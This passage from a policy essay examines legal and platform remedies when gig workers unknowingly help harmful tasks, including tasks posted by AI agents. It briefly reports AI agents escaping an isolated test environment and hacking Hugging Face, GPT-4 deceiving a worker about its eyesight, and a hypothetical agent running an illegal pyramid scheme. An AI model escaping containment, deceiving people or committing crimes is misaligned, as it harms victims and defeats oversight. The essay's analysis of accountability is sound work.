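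Few microtask workers would meet the first requirement, because when harmful tasks are rare, a task with several clues is still unlikely to be harmful. The second requirement would often protect them too, because failing to ask a question may not count as a deliberate action. Krook suggests that taskers with a "don't ask questions" approach might be guilty through wilful ignorance. That seems too broad under the American test, unless the taskers already believed that they were probably helping with a crime. American rules give sellers of exported goods a stricter duty to look into any warning signs they see.

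For some offences a prosecutor need not prove knowledge. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites two cases, from 1943 and 1975, in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior company officers for what their employees had done. The officers could be convicted without having known about it, though an officer who could show he had been powerless to prevent the violation had a defence. Slabe adds that the Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public-welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. Unlike a person drawing boxes, the officers had authority over the work.

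### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, two women smeared a liquid on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader. The liquid was VX, a banned nerve agent, and he died within two hours. Malaysian prosecutors charged Siti Aisyah, an Indonesian, and Doan Thi Huong, a Vietnamese, with murder, which carried a mandatory death sentence. They also charged four North Korean men, who had left the country that morning.

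Both women said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show. Prosecutors agreed that the four men, whom the women knew only by code names, had recruited and trained them and supplied the liquid.

In August 2018 the judge, Azmi Ariffin, ruled that the prosecution had shown enough for the women to have to answer the case, and inferred a "well-planned conspiracy". According to Ng (2018), in *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify*, he relied on the fact that the women aimed at the eyes, where the poison would enter the body faster, and then hurried to separate washrooms. They looked tense before they washed their hands and relaxed afterwards. The Independent reported that he also doubted the prank explanation because there was no hidden crew and nobody had let the target in on the joke.

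Most of these clues are weaker than they look, because the men's story would explain them too. Trainers who wanted a killing could have taught the women to aim at the eyes without saying why. Someone who had just put a strange liquid on a passer-by's face as a prank might well hurry away and wash her hands. A person who knew the liquid was a nerve agent would also have had a strong reason to keep it off her skin. The missing crew is better evidence, since a prank show needs someone to film it and reveal the joke, but a performer could assume the crew was well hidden. Still, the hand-washing might mean that the women knew about the poison, and the judge was entitled to ask them to explain it.

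The murder trial of the two women accused of killing Kim Jong Nam never reached a final verdict. On 11 March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah, the Indonesian defendant, and she flew home that evening. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) reports that the court's order did not amount to an acquittal and that the prosecutor gave no reason for the request. Indonesia had repeatedly lobbied for her release. The Lowy Institute reported that the attorney general's letter to an Indonesian minister mentioned "the good relations" between the countries.

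Huong asked for the same treatment, and prosecutors refused. On 1 April they offered her a lesser charge of causing injury by dangerous means, which carried at most ten years. She pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest. With the usual reduction of a third, her lawyers expected her to be free in early May. BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong Nam* (2019) quotes the new charge, which accused her of intentionally injuring Kim with VX. Her lawyers still maintained that she had not known what the substance was.

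The two results are therefore weak evidence of whether one woman knew more than the other. If both women were telling the truth, the four men murdered Kim through innocent agents, and the women were responsible for an unwelcome prank on a stranger. If the women were lying, all six were murderers. The men were still at large when the case ended, so no court heard from them about what they had told the women.

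### When the planner cannot be convicted

The innocent-agent rule moves responsibility from the person who did the act to whoever used her. If an AI system used her, the rule places responsibility on something no court can convict. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that harm done by AI programs may escape liability where liability depends on intention. The people behind the system may escape liability too, because, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), its autonomous decisions can distance them so far from the act that they lack the required state of mind.

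Krook's main example is a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register the company and organise its meetings. The user did not want a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired people may not know about it.

Krook analyzes five such scenarios, each involving a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker. Of the twenty outcomes, he finds one where the party is clearly liable, ten where liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine where the party is not liable. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself. It matters more whether at least one person can be held responsible for each crime. A user who wanted the crime is responsible, whether he gave his orders to a person or to a program. In the pyramid scheme, by Krook's analysis, only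 a hired worker who knew what was going on could be guilty.

Workers could also suffer because they are easy to find. Krook notes that in the scenario where nobody can identify the user, the worker may be the only identifiable human, so the police would have a strong incentive to hold her responsible. Brock made a similar mistake about Hall, who was the only person he could see who was connected with the threats.

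### Who else could answer for it

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think existing law can fill most of the gap without treating AI systems as persons. Under agency law, someone who lets an agent act for them generally bears the risk of how the agent uses its discretion. Gervais and Nay argue that a company that gives an AI system a broad mandate should bear more of that risk, because it chose to delegate so much. This helps a victim who wants compensation, but a criminal conviction usually also requires a guilty mind.

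For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay look at the decision to release the system. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if he did not foresee the exact harm. A company that knows its agents improvise, and still gives them risky work without safeguards, could be reckless. If the company deliberately avoids testing them, a court might infer knowledge through wilful blindness.

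The disagreement with Krook is largely about how precisely someone must foresee the harm. A developer may be unable to predict a pyramid scheme, but it would find it hard to claim that it had no idea agents might break the law after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A private user who types one vague sentence has a better excuse, but he also has an incentive to keep the sentence vague and not to read the agent's records. A prosecutor could call that wilful blindness only if the user believed that a crime was likely.

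Slabe thinks that existing offences would not cover even the Hugging Face attack, in which no human appears to have intended the crime. Hugging Face did not sue, and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a British one, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Under his version, prosecutors would have to show that an AI system had caused harm above some threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

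His article does not discuss harm that an AI system causes through hired people. A developer might argue that the worker's act broke the chain of cause and effect. That argument is much stronger if the worker knew what she was doing, so harm done through workers who did not know might be easier to trace back to the system that directed them.

Victims can also sue without proving that anyone committed a crime. American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside the strict rules for defective products. Gervais and Nay describe recent cases, including wrongful-death claims against a chatbot company, in which courts have begun to view AI systems as products whose designs can be unsafe. A victim's family could then argue that an agent able to hire strangers should have had better safeguards. The family would still have to show that the design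 led to the injury, perhaps by tracing the connection through dozens of small errands.

Krook's tables leave out the platform that passes on the jobs. A platform could argue that it had no reason to suspect an ordinary errand. That argument would be weaker for the openly abusive jobs on RentAHuman, since Mehta and Deshkumar found so many of them with seven simple rules.

Krook would also make workers take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents, for example by checking before they accept a huge money transfer. That seems fair when the request is alarming. In his conclusion he goes further and proposes strict liability for workers where a risk is common knowledge, so they could be guilty even if they were not at fault. But RentAHuman labelled nearly all its requesters as human, so a worker there could not have known when to take the extra care.

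### Many hands

People can also be to blame for something that no court would punish. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody equally. He argued that a person is responsible if her action or failure to act helped cause the outcome, and if she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He did not accept ignorance that came from negligence as an excuse. The officials at Britain's trade department who kept no written record of the supergun warnings would find it hard to plead ignorance under that condition, since keeping track was part of their job.

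In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz considers people whose own contribution makes no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown. Kutz holds that each airman was still accountable because he had intentionally joined in what the group was doing.

On that view, someone who labels photographs without knowing about their military use is not complicit in it, because she did not mean to take part in a military project. If she finds out and continues, she may become complicit, even though another worker would quickly take her place. Ruth Huddleston's case is harder, because her complicity in the bombing depends on whether the effort she joined was to win the war or to destroy a city.

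Her unease afterwards does not settle whether she is responsible. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a bystander would not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. The data workers who keep blaming themselves for projects that harmed people may be in the same position, connected to the harm without being guilty of it.

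### Is there a duty to ask?

If ignorance excuses a worker only when it is not her own fault, much depends on whether she should have asked, and that depends partly on how much time asking takes. Suppose a question takes five minutes and always gets an honest answer. If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, workers would spend about 833 hours on questions for each harmful task they found. If something about a group of tasks raises the chance to 1 in 100, they would spend a little over eight hours. If the chance is 1 in 2, they would spend ten minutes.

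A worker paid for thirty-second tasks loses the pay for ten of them when she stops to ask one question, so she can hardly have a duty to ask every time. SCOPE's managers had a much stronger duty to ask, because a telephone call to Tahir would have cost them almost nothing compared with the value of the contract.

It also matters whether asking would have produced an answer. Most requesters on Mechanical Turk did not reply personally, and a dishonest one would have lied. A worker may do better to ask somebody else. The boys near Kyiv could in principle have phoned the security service they thought they were helping, but that is a lot to expect of a frightened teenager who has just heard that he might be prosecuted.

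Will, the Appen manager who felt that one project made him part of a war, asked about it and got no further answers. Someone in his position has met his duty to ask but still has to decide whether to continue. The more serious the possible harm, the less justified he is in assuming that all is well when he is refused an answer.

On a microtask site, the duty to ask what a task is for falls on the platform before it falls on any worker, because the platform can ask the requester once on behalf of everyone who will see the task. If asking takes the platform five minutes and 1,000 workers see the task, that is less than a third of a second per worker.

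## Which rules and designs would bring the purpose into view?

A platform that asks clients what a task is for must also decide whom to tell. If it tells the workers, they can refuse a client whose purpose is lawful but unwelcome to them, such as an army that wants drone pictures labelled. Asking does little against clients who lie, because they can lie on a form as easily as in a posting. Detecting them requires someone who can see many tasks at once.

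### The new laws on platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is largely about employment. It presumes that a platform employs the people whose work it directs and controls, unless the platform can prove otherwise. It also limits how platforms may use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It covers remote microtasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides, according to *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

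Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, in writing and in plain language by their first working day, whether software monitors them, what it records and why, which factors count most in its decisions about them, and on what grounds it can close an account or refuse payment. It doesn't require platforms to say what the work is for, so a courier can find out why the software offered her an errand but not why anyone wants it done. The other duties that Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) summarises, such as declaring work to the authorities, don't cover this either.

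But some of the directive's rules would make it safer to ask questions. Platforms may not use such software to process workers' private conversations with one another. Only a human may decide to close an account. If software played a part in refusing a worker's pay, the platform must give her written reasons, whereas requesters on Mechanical Turk could reject work by typing "X".

These rights apply only to work done inside the EU. Toloka was Dutch-owned when it passed on tasks for Russian surveillance companies, but the directive would not have protected its workers in India or Bangladesh.

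Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), and eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. A month earlier, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had reported that no state had fully done so. Either the three acted in November or the two counts use different standards. On the day of the deadline the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports. The Commission can take late states to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a different directive.

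The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, negotiated a treaty on platform work in 2025 and 2026. Its conference adopted the treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers online work such as data labelling, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Platforms must disclose automated decision-making and provide human review, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). Neither summary mentions a duty to tell workers who the client is or what the work is for, and neither does Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*.

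The treaty could protect labellers outside Europe, but only in countries that ratify it and pass laws to implement it. It needs two ratifications to take effect, according to Benin Web TV's *Digital economy* (2026). The American government's delegates voted against it, and India's abstained. Countries that ratify it may exclude some platforms or workers after consultation, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*.

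### Names and end-use labels

Platforms have shown workers the client's name, but on Toloka this helped little because few workers knew what NTechLab was. A platform could add a line saying what the client sells and whether any government has sanctioned it. Someone would need a few minutes to look this up once, and every worker who saw the tasks could use the information.

Dias quotes the sociologist Milagros Miceli, who thinks all workers should know whom they work for and how much profit their work generates. The client's name alone would not tell them what their work is used for. Google makes maps, and it also makes software for the Pentagon, so labellers who saw its name on the Maven tasks would not have known which one they were working on.

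With an end-use label, workers could see directly what a task is for. The requester could pick from a short list, such as driver assistance, medical research, policing, defence, a general dataset for resale, or "withheld". Nobody seems to have tried this on a large platform, but experiments give a rough idea of how it might affect output. Chandler and Kapelner's workers did about 23 per cent more when they thought they were helping cancer research, so clients with popular purposes would gain. Kajackaite's participants did 12 per cent less when their work raised money for the gun lobby. A client who lost 12 per cent of each worker's output would need about 14 per cent more workers to finish on time.

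If the label were voluntary, clients with popular purposes would have a reason to fill it in. Once most of them had, a blank would look suspicious, and clients with slightly less popular purposes would want to fill it in too. This might stop early, since many honest clients wouldn't bother for a modest gain. A compulsory label with a "withheld" option would be more dependable.

The label would be much less useful for spotting crime. If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, and requesters mark half the harmful tasks "withheld" but only 1 in 100 innocent ones, a worker who refused every task marked "withheld" would turn away about 200 innocent tasks for each harmful one.

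### Opting out in advance

Kauffman, who stopped labelling desert footpaths, proposes a box that workers could tick to avoid projects that build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already ask applicants about the devices they own, the music they like and the shops they use, and use the answers to decide which tasks each person sees. She writes that if a platform can exclude her from a task because she doesn't own an iPhone, it could also exclude her from work she objects to.

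The box would reveal very little, because a worker who ticked it would never see the tasks. She would not have to refuse anything, so no requester could punish her for refusing, and she would not have to investigate a company for a job worth 25 cents. To know which tasks to hide, the platform would need every requester to state the category of end use, though not necessarily a name or any details. Kauffman's article gives no example of a platform that offers such a box.

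Large clients could tolerate opt-outs from simple work as easily as a boycott. Clients who depend on rare skills, such as buyers of Somali transcripts, have the most reason to resist opt-outs. Workers in a refugee camp, who have few other jobs to choose from, might also feel unable to opt out.

The default also matters. In the experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, people were least likely to stay ignorant when they would get the information unless they declined it. By analogy, a platform could leave military work out of workers' lists until they agreed to receive it. The client would have a smaller workforce, but one that had consented.

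### Is the requester a program?

The EU's AI Act addresses one thing a job can hide, which is whether the worker is dealing with an AI. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn this no later than the start of the interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it extends to AI agents and to providers outside the EU whose systems people use inside it.

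Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of Article 50. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market got until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output, and until February 2027 to meet a requirement on detecting watermarks, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's note *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. The duty to disclose an AI was not delayed. A system that both talks to people and generates text has extra time only for the marking, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*.

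GPT-4's excuse about its eyesight is the kind of deception the duty is meant to prevent, but a job posting may fall outside it. In *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists direct communication between the system and a person among the conditions. An agent that messages an applicant clearly meets that condition. It is less clear that an agent meets it by filling in a website form that people read later.

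The Act also makes an exception when it is obvious that the other party is an AI. A provider would have a weak claim to this exception on RentAHuman, despite the site's slogan, "Robots need your body", because two thirds of the postings there came through the ordinary web page. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt too, unless the public uses them to report offences. Article 50 also covers only what the requester is, so an agent could comply by announcing that it is an AI and then give a false reason for the errand.

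Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the marketplace should show workers how each posting arrived. RentAHuman's server already records whether a job came through the web page or one of the channels for software, and the requester cannot set that record. Displaying it would take almost no work and would be more reliable than the "human" label. The record would not prove that an AI had thought of the job, just as it did not for the 99 postings in the study.

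The marking rule might give workers another clue. If an AI system writes a job description for workers in Europe, the text should carry a mark that the platform's software could detect and show to them. The mark would also appear if a person had an AI write up his own idea, and it would be lost if someone retyped the text. According to the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only passes on other people's AI-generated content has no duty under this rule, though the Commission encourages it to preserve the marks.

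### Checking who is behind an account

With an identity check, the platform learns who is paying, even if the workers don't. A banned requester then finds it harder to come back under a new name, a tactic that also weakened Turkopticon's reviews. For a job that an AI agent posts, the check would link the account to a person or company that a court could question.

A "certified" badge can mean little. RentAHuman gave one to some accounts, and Mehta and Deshkumar found it on several of the abusive postings. A proper check costs more, because someone has to inspect documents, and it puts off people who want to hire a stranger for a single ten-dollar job. Such a check also doesn't guarantee anything about the purpose of the work. B.S.A. Tahir, who ordered the centrifuge parts in Malaysia, was a real businessman using his own name, and he would have passed.

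An agent's owner can know as little about the purpose of the work as the workers do. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore also propose that the software connecting agents to a marketplace should ask for a human's approval before hiring anyone for a risky kind of job. The owner would then see every such job, which no single worker does. How much this helps would depend on whether the owner read the requests or approved them out of habit.

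### Seven screening rules

Screening means searching postings for signs of abuse before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven screening rules on RentAHuman. Five flag wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords, getting past login codes, impersonating someone or following social media pages. Another flags contact or payment outside the site, and the last flags jobs that offer many places at low pay.

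The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings. The last rule flagged 35 of these, including the only false alarm. At five minutes per flagged posting, a member of staff could have checked the whole site in under four and a half hours. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that the site was moderating its postings at the time.

The test is less impressive than it sounds. Mehta and Deshkumar say that labelling the postings by hand before writing the rules prevented circular reasoning, but it also meant that they knew what the rules had to find. They later reviewed two borderline postings that the rules had caught and counted both as abusive. They did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms. A fair trial would apply the same rules to postings from a later month, labelled by people who had not seen the results.

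The study has 35 abusive postings in its classes but 51 in its test of the rules, so at least 16 of them belong to no class.

None of the seven rules targets reconnaissance, the largest class, which includes the calls to a library about its opening hours. The study reports that the rules caught every posting labelled as abusive, so they must have caught those calls for an incidental reason, such as the pay. The rules detect crude abuse that the requester made little effort to hide. They would have found nothing in an order to collect a package from a farmhouse in Ohio.

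### Sharing warnings between platforms

Export control can work even when no single seller sees the whole project, because firms report their suspicions to an authority that hears from all of them. There seems to be no public example of microtask or errand platforms reporting suspicions to a shared authority in this way.

The gain could be large, provided that platforms act only when more than one of them flags a requester. In a hypothetical case, a million requesters each use the same five platforms, and 100 of them are harmful. Each platform's screening flags 30 per cent of the harmful requesters and mistakenly flags 0.4 per cent of the innocent ones, about the false-alarm rate in the RentAHuman test. The platforms make their mistakes independently.

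| Who acts, and when | Harmful requesters flagged (of 100) | Innocent requesters flagged | Chance that a flagged requester is harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, on its own flags | 30 | 4,000 | 0.7 |
| All five, if any one flags | 83 | 19,800 | 0.4 |
| All five, if at least two flag | 47 | 160 | 23 |

Sharing a blacklist without requiring two flags makes things worse, because one platform's mistake would shut an innocent client out of all five. Requiring two flags catches fewer harmful requesters than acting on any single flag, but nearly one in four of the requesters it singles out is harmful, enough to justify a phone call. In practice, the platforms' mistakes would not be fully independent, since an honest client with a good reason for secrecy might worry all of them. Sharing also doesn't help when a requester uses only one platform.

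To compare flags, platforms would have to match requesters' accounts. Requesters can change their display names, so platforms would need verified identities or payment details. These are sensitive, and sharing them would tell competitors something about each other's customers. An authority could hold the records instead. The directive already obliges platforms to declare work in the country where people do it, and Poland's draft law adds detailed reporting duties, according to The Legal 500's briefing. Those declarations concern the workers, but a state that collects them could also ask who ordered the work.

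### Which objections each remedy survives

| Remedy | Trade secrets | National security | Privacy of people in the data | Reuse nobody foresaw | Workers ignore it | Buyers lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's name | No | No | Not always | No | Partly | Partly |
| End-use label | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Opt-out | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Notice of an AI | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
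| Identity check | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Screening | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Shared warnings | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

Confidentiality is a good reason not to name clients, but companies can still tell workers what the work is for. A carmaker's rivals would learn little from the phrase "driver assistance" unless the carmaker was named.

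Disclosure is harder to reconcile with national security. Labelling a task "defence" would show a foreign intelligence service which tasks to study. The service could learn the same from an opt-out by opening two accounts, opting out on one, and seeing which tasks disappeared. Governments could instead give such work to people who had agreed in advance to do defence tasks.

The privacy of the people in the data can also be a reason to tell workers less. A surname on a fragment of a form becomes more revealing when the worker knows which clinic sent it, but workers could still be told the purpose without the clinic's name. In other cases, privacy is a reason to tell workers more. In 2024, Dias found a project that paid workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico between $2 and $20 for ten videos of a child playing or blowing out candles. Appen did not answer her questions about the purpose or clients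 of this and similar projects. To protect the child's privacy, a parent deciding whether to sell such videos needs to know the client's name and the end use.

Workers would certainly ignore some labels. Drivers in California used the trip details once Uber showed them, but a destination affects what a driver earns, unlike the end use of a photograph. An opt-out avoids the problem because a worker decides once, and the remedies that rely on the platform don't need her attention.

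A buyer can lie on a label, just as he can on an export's end-use statement. Making him sign one still has some value, because a written lie gives the platform grounds to close his account and keep his deposit, and gives a prosecutor evidence that he knew he had something to hide. This deters companies with a reputation and a bank account in their own name, but it would hardly have deterred the callers who sent Lo-Letha Hall to William Brock's house.

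Nearly every measure in the table fails when a dataset is reused, except the notice that the requester is an AI. For example, an honest label on the COCO tasks would have read "general research". A platform could require buyers to report when a dataset passes to someone else or is put to military use. The platform knows who worked on each batch, so it could then tell those workers. It would be too late for them to take the work back, but they could decide whether to accept the next batch.
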